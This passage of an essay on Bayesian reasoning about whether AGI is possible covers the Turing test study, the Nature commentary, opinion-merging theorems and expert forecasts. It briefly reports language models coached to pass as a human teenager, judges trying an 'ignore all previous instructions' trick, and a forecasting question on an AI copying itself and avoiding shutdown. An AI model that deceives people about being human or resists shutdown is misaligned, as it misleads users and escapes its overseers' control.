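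Emma could do this only because she already doubted the test. If she had given its validity a probability of 0.9, her probability of impossibility would have fallen to 0.85, and with 0.99 it would have fallen to 0.42. A person who praises a test while machines are failing it can't adopt Emma's 0.6 once a machine passes.

### Why the test takes most of the blame

The philosopher Jon Dorling made a calculation like Emma's for a real case in 1979, and revisited it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982). Astronomers had observed that the moon was slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculations from Newton's theory matched the observations, which people took as a triumph for Newton. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.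 They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter.

Dorling gave a typical astronomer of the time a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary. After the mismatch, the theory was still at 0.897, but the auxiliary had fallen to 0.003. With T for the theory and A for the auxiliary, his formula amounts to this:

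odds on T after = odds on T before / (1 + r × odds on A before)

Here r is the probability of the result if T is false and A is true, divided by its probability if A is false. Dorling set r at 1/50 because he thought only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by plausibility, would have predicted the moon's observed acceleration. The odds on the auxiliary were 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds on Newton's theory shrank by a factor of only 1.03. For Emma, r is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, and the factor is 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.375.

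Dorling shows that the belief that starts out more probable can still lose more probability. If the astronomer starts with a probability of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the astronomer ends with 0.56 and 0.067. Newton's theory loses little because its rivals can't explain the result any better. Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism. Living standards rose, as nearly every rival theory would have predicted, so in Dorling's view the result was bound to count heavily against Marx's theory.

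Emma's rival theory, that computers can be generally intelligent, doesn't explain the pass very well, because she thinks this computer would have only a 5% chance of being generally intelligent even if AGI were possible. Suppose she had instead put that chance at 80%, thinking that engineers would very likely have built AGI by now if it were possible. Her probability that AGI is impossible would then have fallen to 73%. Two people with the same prior and the same opinion of the test can therefore react quite differently to a pass, because they disagree about how close AGI would be if it were possible.

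Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, objects that Dorling's approach begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. He proposes updating only on the fact that the theory and the auxiliary can't both be true. In Emma's case this means deleting the first row of the table and scaling up the other three, which leaves impossibility at 0.88 and validity at 0.07. If the two beliefs are independent, this method always lowers the one that started out less probable by the larger factor.

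Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification assumes far more than it seems to. Emma, for instance, thought a pass was four times as likely if the test was invalid as if it was valid and AGI was possible. Strevens's method ignores this further reason to blame the test. The two methods would agree if a pass were equally likely in all three remaining rows. In Emma's case, their probabilities that AGI is impossible differ by only 0.05, so she keeps most of her belief either way.

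Mayo makes a more basic objection, that if an astronomer swapped the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary, the same calculation would put the blame on Newton's theory. She concludes that such calculations can reconstruct a decision about what to blame but can't justify it. She also distinguishes between having evidence that an auxiliary is false and lacking good grounds to rule out an error in it. The moon's behaviour alone showed at most that an error couldn't be ruled out, but giving the auxiliary a probability of 0.003 implies evidence that it is false. Emma, too, is now 98% sure that the test is faulty, though she has never examined it.

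Emma's conclusion follows from her premises, and she may have had good reasons for them. But Mayo is right that her conclusion gives nobody else a reason to distrust the test. To persuade someone with a different prior, Emma would have to find the fault in it.

### Ten tests instead of one

Each pass like this one multiplies the odds that AGI is possible by 1.375. Suppose ten different computers pass ten different tests, and that any faults in the tests are unrelated. Emma starts with odds of 1 to 19, and the ten passes multiply them by about 24 (1.375¹⁰), so she ends up with a probability of 0.56 that computers can be generally intelligent. It was reasonable to write off each test, but each pass still lowered her confidence in her original belief a little, because that belief can now be true only if all ten tests are invalid.

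Passing several tests is stronger evidence that AGI is possible if the same computer passes them all, since one generally intelligent machine would explain every pass. Suppose that if AGI is possible, this computer has a 0.05 chance of being generally intelligent, in which case it would pass any valid test. Suppose also that passing one invalid test doesn't make it more likely to pass the next. Two passes by this computer then multiply the odds that AGI is possible by about 4.6, compared with 1.9 if two unrelated computers pass one test each.

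All this fails if the tests share a flaw. Suppose that either the solutions to all ten are on the internet and every test is invalid, or none are and every test is valid. If ten different computers pass, the first pass multiplies the odds by 1.375, but after the second the combined factor is only 1.09. Each further pass is more likely if the tests are easy to cheat on than if only a rare generally intelligent machine could pass, so Emma becomes surer of the flaw. After all ten, the odds are almost exactly where they started, and she is back at 0.95. If one computer takes all ten tests instead, and any computer that can exploit the flaw once can do so every time, the ten passes count as one and leave her at 0.93.

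Real tests are only partly independent of one another. Many are short, have answers that software can mark, and cover subjects that people write about online. A sceptic can therefore reasonably count ten passes as fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, but dismissing them all requires a specific flaw that affects every test.

### The AI effect

AI researchers have long complained that people stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. Pamela McCorduck described the habit in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

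A single case of the AI effect may be no worse than what Emma did. People who thought chess required general intelligence were right to change their minds after Deep Blue. But someone who has since dismissed translation, Winograd schemas and the first ARC-AGI puzzles in the same way should be at least somewhat less confident that computers can't be generally intelligent. To justify not changing their confidence at all, they would need to identify a flaw that the tests share.

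These tests may share a flaw, since people chose all the tasks by what seems to take intelligence in a person. But that flaw doesn't explain recent results as well, because the systems that now pass such tests are general-purpose models.

Sometimes people change their definition of general intelligence instead of their opinion of the test. Someone who decides that it must include having goals of one's own is asking a different question and needs a new prior for it, but hasn't found a fault in a puzzle test. This is legitimate if they say so. If they don't, the machine can appear to have failed at something it wasn't tested on.

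### Telling a revision from an excuse

A revision is more likely to be justified if its author can show the test's fault without mentioning that a machine passed. The argument "It can't require intelligence, because a computer did it" relies entirely on the machine's success. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the engineers could instead point to automatic checks that rejected correct repairs. The proposal that Neptune existed could also be checked independently, since anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet.

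It also helps if the critic applies the same standard to people. If memorised answers disqualify a machine, they should also disqualify a student. If one careless mistake proves that a machine doesn't understand arithmetic, then almost nobody understands it. The standard can differ when a test is valid for people but not for machines. A person who passes a medical exam can usually also hold a conversation and find the way home, whereas a program that passes may be able to do neither. But a critic who claims this about a test should explain what it fails to measure in machines, and preferably demonstrate it.

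A doubt is also more credible if the critic stated it before the result. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called that score clear evidence that leading models had far less than human-level general intelligence. It added that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. Taken literally, the two claims break the rule that anyone who counts failures as evidence must also count passes. The post may have meant only that a pass would be weak evidence. Either way, it raised this doubt before models scored above 90%, so the doubt was not an excuse invented afterwards.

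Stating standards in advance can also matter for contracts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until the panel verifies such a claim. If the panel chose its definition only after seeing the system, each company would have a reason to push for the definition that suited it.

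A revision can be justified without having all these features. The faults in SWE-bench Verified were real, even though nobody had pointed them out when the test was released. But a revision with none of these features deserves suspicion.

### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge chatted with both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Participants took turns as judges and human partners.

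Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others were also told to pose as an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, usually wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't know much about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often judges took each system for the human, over 1,023 games:

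| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 as the 19-year-old | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 as the 19-year-old | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. When GPT-4.5 played a teenager, judges were right only 27% of the time. Judges would be right 50% of the time against a perfect imitation of a person, so these judges must have relied on misleading signs of humanity.

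The reasons judges gave most often suggest that some of these signs were style, such as a typing error, and how smoothly the conversation went. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions.

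Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in each game. Their argument is not entirely convincing, because they picked the teenage character for doing best among five sets of instructions in a pilot study, while the human partners got no such coaching. The instructions raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human from 36% to 73%, an increase that is hard to attribute to greater intelligence.

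Doubting the Turing test as a measure of general intelligence is therefore justified. The effect of the instructions is independent evidence that the test is flawed, and coaching would presumably help people too. Critics have also said since the 1960s that judges are easily fooled. Jones and Bergen call the test fundamentally a measure of humanlikeness and treat the result as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

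Others have read the result in opposite ways. In an article for their university, Johnson presents it as the future that Turing had asked about. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use the Turing test to show how easily systems can game a benchmark, in this case by using superficial conversational cues to fool gullible judges who aren't experts. They cite an older chatbot, Eugene Goostman, which also posed as a teenager. Whether experts would judge GPT-4.5 more accurately remains open. Judges in the 2025 study who knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate, but Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts.

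### The *Nature* commentary and its critics

In early 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by four researchers at the same university, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test study) and David Danks. They argued that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, they think general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking.

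They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They say that the best models meet the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their argument that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check for understanding, so it would be unfair to demand this of machines.

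The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments there that the comparison leaves out relevant information. A quick look in a grocery store is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if people had spent years making convincing fake fruit and some of it might be on the shelf. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is part of the evidence that intelligence produced it. This is a good argument about false-pass rates, because the same answer can have a different false-pass rate for people than for machines.

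But Maudlin goes further, bringing up a look-up table like Block's. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers and still be much smaller than the universe. The models prove this only if they are unintelligent, which the commentary disputes. Here he interprets their performance according to what he already believes about them, much as Emma did. He says that output alone would never persuade him, but he could still change his mind if researchers found that the models work similarly enough to people.

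Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and the longer version online. They say that a model can score well even when its abilities are fragile, and cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. In another study they describe, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but people became less confident when there was little evidence, while the models' confidence tended to stay high.

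These findings are good reasons to discount a score. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate their case when they write that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. They accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably score well, so a good score must be at least weak evidence of general intelligence unless systems without it are just as likely to get one. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, although they reject economic definitions of AGI. The estimate may partly reflect how reliable the systems are, but it is indirect evidence at best. They also remark that solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombined known techniques, but they wrote this before GPT-6 Astra's results on conjectures chosen to be harder.

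Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Chen and colleagues count a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that today's models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it answered only when asked. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider the lack of lasting goals a serious shortcoming. They rely on an older tradition, including a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and finds the comparison with the oracle much too brief to show otherwise.

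Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that models need far more examples than children do. They say that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one. Under Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, so Chollet and Chen's group could agree about every game the two masters played and still disagree about which master is more intelligent.

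Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues change their definition. They first measure machines by what humans can do, then call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that need a body. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story agrees that it might be intelligent, but says it would still lack some of the abilities in their definition.

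Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that today's systems fall short of general intelligence, not that a computer could never have it. This exchange therefore hardly concerns whether general intelligence is possible in a computer. No test score will settle whether general intelligence includes having goals or a body. The claim that the models break down when a task changes slightly is easier to resolve, because researchers can change the task and see what happens.

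## Whether evidence brings people with different priors together

When researchers change a task and publish the results, everyone can see them. Ben and Carla give the possibility claim prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, but they agree about how to interpret a test, so enough shared results should bring them together. Suppose that computers of unrelated design pass unrelated tests, each as hard as Ben's harder one, and that each computer had a 0.1 chance of being generally intelligent if any computer can be. Each pass then multiplies both people's odds on the claim by 9.9.

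| Passes so far | Ben | Carla | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first pass moves Ben's and Carla's probabilities further apart, because multiplying the odds by the same factor changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0. Ben's odds stay 999 times as high as Carla's. They end up agreeing only because both probabilities get close to 1, where even a 999-fold difference in odds makes little difference to the probability. Someone who saw only the first two passes might easily conclude that evidence could not bring them together.

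### The merging theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. If two people with different priors watch the same stream of observations, and neither gives a probability of 0 to anything the other considers possible, then each should believe with probability 1 that their predictions about everything still to come will converge. The theorem uses a strict measure of closeness, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. Parmigiani's summary, in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), is that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree once they share enough data.

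QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a biased coin. A sceptic expects heads about 11% of the time and an optimist about 89%. Their opinions work as if each had already seen nine tosses, with one head for the sceptic and eight for the optimist. In a simulation, the coin then comes up heads in 64.3% of 600 tosses. The sceptic now expects heads with a probability of about 63.5% and the optimist 64.7%. Their full opinions about the coin's bias still differ noticeably, with a distance of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it started at 0.99. (Strictly, a different theorem guarantees agreement when the coin has one fixed bias, as QuantEcon points out.)

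Carla satisfies the theorem's condition because 0.001 is greater than 0. A person who gives the possibility claim a probability of exactly 0 does not, and no results will bring that person closer to Ben. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, find it odd that two people at 0.99 and 0.01 can satisfy the condition when two people at 0 and one in a million, who seem to agree almost completely, cannot. They also deny that rationality requires the condition. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with an endless series of coin tosses, people can't avoid giving some of them a probability of 0, and different people may give 0 to different ones.

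The theorem is also limited to predictions of what people will observe, and this limitation matters more for AGI. Suppose Carla's doubts come from Searle, and she and Ben watch a chatbot for years until they predict its every answer equally well. They may still disagree as much as before about whether it understands anything, because nothing they observed depended on that.

### Disagreeing about what a result means

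Ben and Carla agreed that a pass on the harder test was worth a factor of 9.9. In practice, people are often unsure how much a result should count. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied two people who see endless signals but are unsure how often each signal would occur if a claim were true or false. They learn how often each signal actually occurs. But that frequency may be possible whether the claim is true or false, and the two people can disagree about which makes it more likely.

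Suppose Fay and Gus both assign a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a system is generally intelligent. The system then takes thousands of tests and passes 90% of them. Fay thinks this pass rate is four times as likely for a generally intelligent system as for any other, so she moves to 0.8. Gus thinks it is equally likely for either, so he stays at 0.5. Another thousand tests would measure the pass rate more precisely, but they wouldn't settle whether it is evidence of general intelligence.

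Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two people who are nearly sure how to read the signals can still be almost sure they will end up significantly apart. This can happen with arbitrarily small doubt, but not with every kind of doubt. In their main example, lasting disagreement is possible if the probability people give to different frequencies falls off slowly with distance from the one they expect. If it falls off very fast, as with a bell curve, the two people end up close together. Two people may also nearly agree for a long time before drifting apart, since fine differences in interpretation start to matter only when there is a great deal of data.

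Part of the reason is that people start to question good evidence when they see much more of it than they expected. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. The president would be impressed by a candidate for promotion with three papers there, and more impressed by one with five. But if a candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt that the journal was so selective. A sceptic who sees every new model pass a test may likewise come to distrust the test, even if the sceptic's initial doubt about it was slight.

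Two AI safety researchers accepted some of the same evidence in a written debate but disagreed about what it meant. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues with Abram Demski, whom he understands to put about 50% on a general intelligence that rapidly improves itself by 2029. Both accepted that the models of the time did badly on truly novel tasks and needed far more data than people do. Tsvi took this as a sign that the models lacked many of the ideas needed to make a strong mind, so their successes elsewhere were weak evidence. Demski thought the shortfall was temporary. He pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models to roughly the level of GPT-2 on about as much language as a person learns from. He also cited OpenAI's o1, which had persuaded him that the big laboratories could change their methods when the old ones stopped working.

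Astra's later proofs of Erdős conjectures are relevant to their disagreement about novelty. They provide little evidence on the other disagreement, because Astra was trained on vastly more text than any child hears.

### When the same result pushes people apart

The result moved Fay's view but not Gus's. A result can also move two reasonable people in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that White is winning. One believes that Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes that Jones is playing White and concludes that Jones is better.

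In a version with a machine, using invented numbers, a system gets a perfect score on a puzzle test. Hana and Ivan agree on how likely this was in each of four cases. They think a perfect score is most likely from a system that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles and has no general intelligence, because it only has to repeat familiar patterns. A generally intelligent system would work out each answer and occasionally make a mistake.

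| | Generally intelligent | Not generally intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| No practice on similar puzzles | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| A lot of practice | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Hana thinks there is a 10% chance that the system had such practice, and Ivan thinks 90%. For Hana, the chance of a flawless score is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 if the system is generally intelligent, and 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098 if it isn't. The Bayes factor is about 3.3, so her probability that the system is generally intelligent rises from 0.60 to 0.83. For Ivan, the same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.722, a Bayes factor of 0.66, so his probability falls from 0.40 to 0.31. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 0.20 to 0.52.

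Another puzzle test would probably widen the gap between Hana and Ivan, but finding out how the developers trained the system would narrow it. If the system had no practice, the factor is 0.3/0.02 = 15 for both of them, which puts Hana at 0.96 and Ivan at 0.91. If it had a lot of practice, the factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which puts them at 0.48 and 0.29. Either way, they are closer than they were after the score alone.

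Jern and colleagues prove that this kind of divergence requires a third factor, such as the practice in this example, that can affect the result without changing whether the claim is true. If the result depends only on whether the claim is true, and people agree on how it depends on that, it must move their beliefs in the same direction. They apply this to a famous 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters crime. Each side became more convinced of its own view. Jern and colleagues show that this response, which psychologists took as plainly irrational, could be reasonable for readers who suspect that researchers tend to find what they already believe and who think that most researchers disagree with them.

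People can even start out agreeing and end up disagreeing after they see the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give some event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the event is rain tomorrow. Before a fair coin is tossed, both give a probability of 0.5 that either it will land heads and tomorrow will be rainy, or it will land tails and tomorrow will be dry. Once they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for this become 0.1 and 0.9. Two people who give the same probability that the next model will be an AGI may also agree only by accident.

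This doesn't show that all polarisation is rational. Hana couldn't have known in advance that the test would make her more confident, because anything less than a flawless score would have lowered her probability. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the standard theory requires people's present opinion to match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will drift. A student who joins a company where everyone expects AGI within five years can guess what a few years there will do to their views. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most rational explanations of polarisation don't account for this predictability. He thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if some standard assumptions are wrong.

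### Aumann's agreement theorem

Whereas Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors who see the same evidence, in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann considered people with the same prior who have seen different evidence. Suppose two such people tell each other their current probability for some claim, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if both are honest and perfectly rational, the two probabilities must be equal, even if they share none of their evidence. If one has said 5% and the other 90%, each number is a clue to what the other person has seen, and they keep revising and announcing new numbers until they agree.

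This is so unlike real arguments that people look for the assumption that fails. Aaronson found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the conversation doesn't have to take absurdly long, though he at first suspected it might. The number of messages needed to agree within a margin ε, except with a small probability δ, grows at most in proportion to 1/(δε²). For a margin of ten percentage points and a 10% chance of failure, the bound is 1,000 messages times some constant, and it doesn't increase with how much the two people know.

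Aaronson concludes that the important question is where different priors come from. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the differences reflect evidence they could share with each other. If they trace their differences back far enough, the only ones left might be in their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they hold because of their genes.

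Carla's 0.001 is a prior only in relation to the computer test. She got it from an argument she can show to Ben. This makes their disagreement easier to work on than it looks, though not as easy as in Aumann's theorem. The perfect reasoners in the theorem would already know whether every argument was valid, whereas Ben and Carla can read the same proof and disagree about whether the third step works.

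### Events without precedent

A 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, argues that for some questions, evidence won't overcome differences in priors soon enough to be useful. Its main example is the chance that AI destroys humanity. The post calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give about the same answer from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because everyone accepts the laws of motion and each new telescope observation narrows the estimate.

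With AI, the post says, people disagree about the mechanism itself. A pessimist's model and an optimist's can both fit everything that has happened so far equally well. The Bayes factor between them is then 1, and another quiet year doesn't change their relative odds. When a result does matter, the two sides may interpret it differently. If a new model finds many security holes in software, for example, one side might see a dangerous ability and the other a way to repair the software. The gap between the two sides then fluctuates instead of shrinking.

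A commenter objected that this proves too much. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still work out from physics that a moon-sized rock heading for them was dangerous. The commenter argued that strong evidence is common, and that people who argue about AI constantly appeal to things they could check, such as how algorithms and economies behave, so an ideal reasoner could settle the question with what is already known. The post's author replied that the aliens agree about gravity, and that even a lot of data doesn't help unless it distinguishes between the two models. Because models have separable parts, a person can always keep the part about catastrophe and replace the part about everyday progress with one that fits the data.

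The post is right that data have to discriminate between views. But a model that gave a low probability to some development loses support when it happens, and replacing parts of the model afterwards doesn't restore that support. Landgrebe and Smith's forecasts about conversation are an example. Both sides in the AI debate have made predictions, and some have failed, so the Bayes factor between their views as originally stated isn't exactly 1. The post is more convincing about the final step, from very capable AI to disaster, for which there may be few intermediate observations.

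Evidence is more likely to bring people together on whether artificial general intelligence is possible. Every new system is a direct attempt to build it, and a single success would settle the question for people who agree on a definition and on how to recognise one. The post's remedy, agreeing on earlier events that both sides would interpret the same way and then watching for them, would also help here.

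### How far experts move

All these theorems describe people who follow Bayes's rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how closely political experts follow it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Before an outcome was known, he asked experts how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Under Bayes's rule, those answers determine how much the outcome should change an expert's confidence. After the outcome was known, he asked the experts again how confident they were in their view.

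Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a view that gives an event a 20% chance, while the rival view gives it a 60% chance. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the expert's view should fall from 4 to 1.33, which lowers the expert's confidence from 80% to 57%. Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed generally changed their confidence less than they should have. Foxes, his term for experts who draw on many small ideas, moved about three fifths of the required distance, which would leave this expert at 66%. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, moved only about a fifth of the distance, which would leave the expert at 75%.

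The experts justified keeping their views by saying that a failed prediction had almost come true, that it would come true later, or that the conditions it depended on had never been met. Some of these reasons may have been correct. But experts rarely used them to discount predictions that had succeeded, and many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which studied a disagreement about AI more directly. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked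 for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2024 that neither group had moved substantially toward the other. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in odds narrowed from a factor of about 330 to about 210, which is still very large.

One of the best short-term questions was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point, averaged over the possible answers. The groups disagreed more about the distant future and about who had the burden of proof. Sceptics wanted very strong support for such a drastic claim, while the worried group thought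 that creating something smarter than people was dangerous unless shown otherwise.

The study was small and concerned the risks of AI rather than whether AGI is possible. A person can be sure that AGI is possible and also that it will be harmless. The sceptics don't seem to have thought powerful AI impossible. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some of them saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over that period, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

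The institute has also asked a larger panel when AGI will arrive, defining it as AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who gave both of the experts' answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. So experts and superforecasters can roughly agree on timing even though similar groups disagreed widely on risk. The survey took place several months before Astra's results, and the institute has warned that the median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

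### Two people who changed their minds

Some people do change their minds considerably. In a podcast interview from June 2023, Hofstadter said that some of his deepest beliefs about the mind were collapsing. He had long thought that machines with human-level intelligence were probably centuries away. He described being shaken by the successes of computers at chess, Go and translation, and then by language models. Much of his work builds on the idea that thinking depends on loops, in which a system refers back to itself. He had not expected anything like thinking to come from a language model, which computes each word in a single forward pass through its network.

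The next month he published an article in *The Atlantic* complaining that GPT-4's imitation of his writing was hollow and misstated his reasons for writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He could dislike what the model wrote and still be astonished that such a system could write it.

The other case is Aaronson, who described his change of mind in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017. He wrote that ten years earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well, on so many problems, with only faster computers and more data. One of his examples was a program that beat every human at Go without learning from any human games. He thought honesty required him to update, and he began to take the risks of AI more seriously. But he didn't become certain of anything. In the same post he criticised Chollet for claiming to show that an intelligence explosion was impossible, and called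 this certainty as unwarranted as Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

Neither Hofstadter nor Aaronson changed his mind because of a single score. Hofstadter had a theory under which such networks were very unlikely to succeed, and Aaronson was impressed that the same few methods kept working on different problems. Their changes of mind roughly follow Bayes's rule, but two cases prove little about people in general. People can also change their minds for less respectable reasons. Demski admits that his expected date for superintelligence has varied from years to decades depending on whom he talked to last.

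### Arguing without a shared prior

People who can't agree on a prior can still report their Bayes factors separately from their priors. If Carla says a pass on the harder test multiplies her odds by 90, Ben can see that she isn't dismissing the test and that they disagree only about the prior. Hana and Ivan would learn from their different factors that they disagree about the system's training. Someone with a different prior could also use any of these factors, as long as the person reporting it explains the assumptions behind it.

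It also helps to say in advance what would change one's mind and by how much. Tetlock could tell that his experts moved too little only because they had done this. The statement should cover both possible results. Someone who promises to raise their estimate from 0.10 to 0.40 if a system passes a test, and who expects a pass with a probability of 0.2, has to lower the estimate to 0.025 if the system fails, because 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10. Many people who name an impressive result that would persuade them have probably never worked out how far their estimate should fall if it doesn't happen.

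Betting gives people a reason to be careful about such statements. Ben and Carla can't easily bet on whether AGI is possible, since Carla could never collect, but they can bet on a test. Ben puts the probability of a pass on the easier test at 33% and Carla puts it at 30%, so they have little to bet about. On the harder test, Ben puts it at 5.5% and Carla at 1.0%. If Ben pays Carla $3 for a promise of $100 in case of a pass, he expects to gain $2.45 and she expects to gain $1.99. They disagree most about an event that both think unlikely, so they may need to make many such bets before they learn much from the results.

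In June 2022 Scott Alexander made a $100 bet with Vitor, a reader of his blog who doubted that image generators would soon learn to combine several details correctly. They agreed on five descriptions, including one of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a program got every detail right in at least one of ten tries for at least three of the descriptions.

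After three months, Alexander announced that he had won the bet with Google's Imagen, using robots in place of the people in the descriptions. Readers objected that the pictures didn't quite match the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms before the deadline. Alexander took this as a sign that there may be no deep difference between understanding a scene and matching patterns well enough, but the terms didn't require Vitor to agree.
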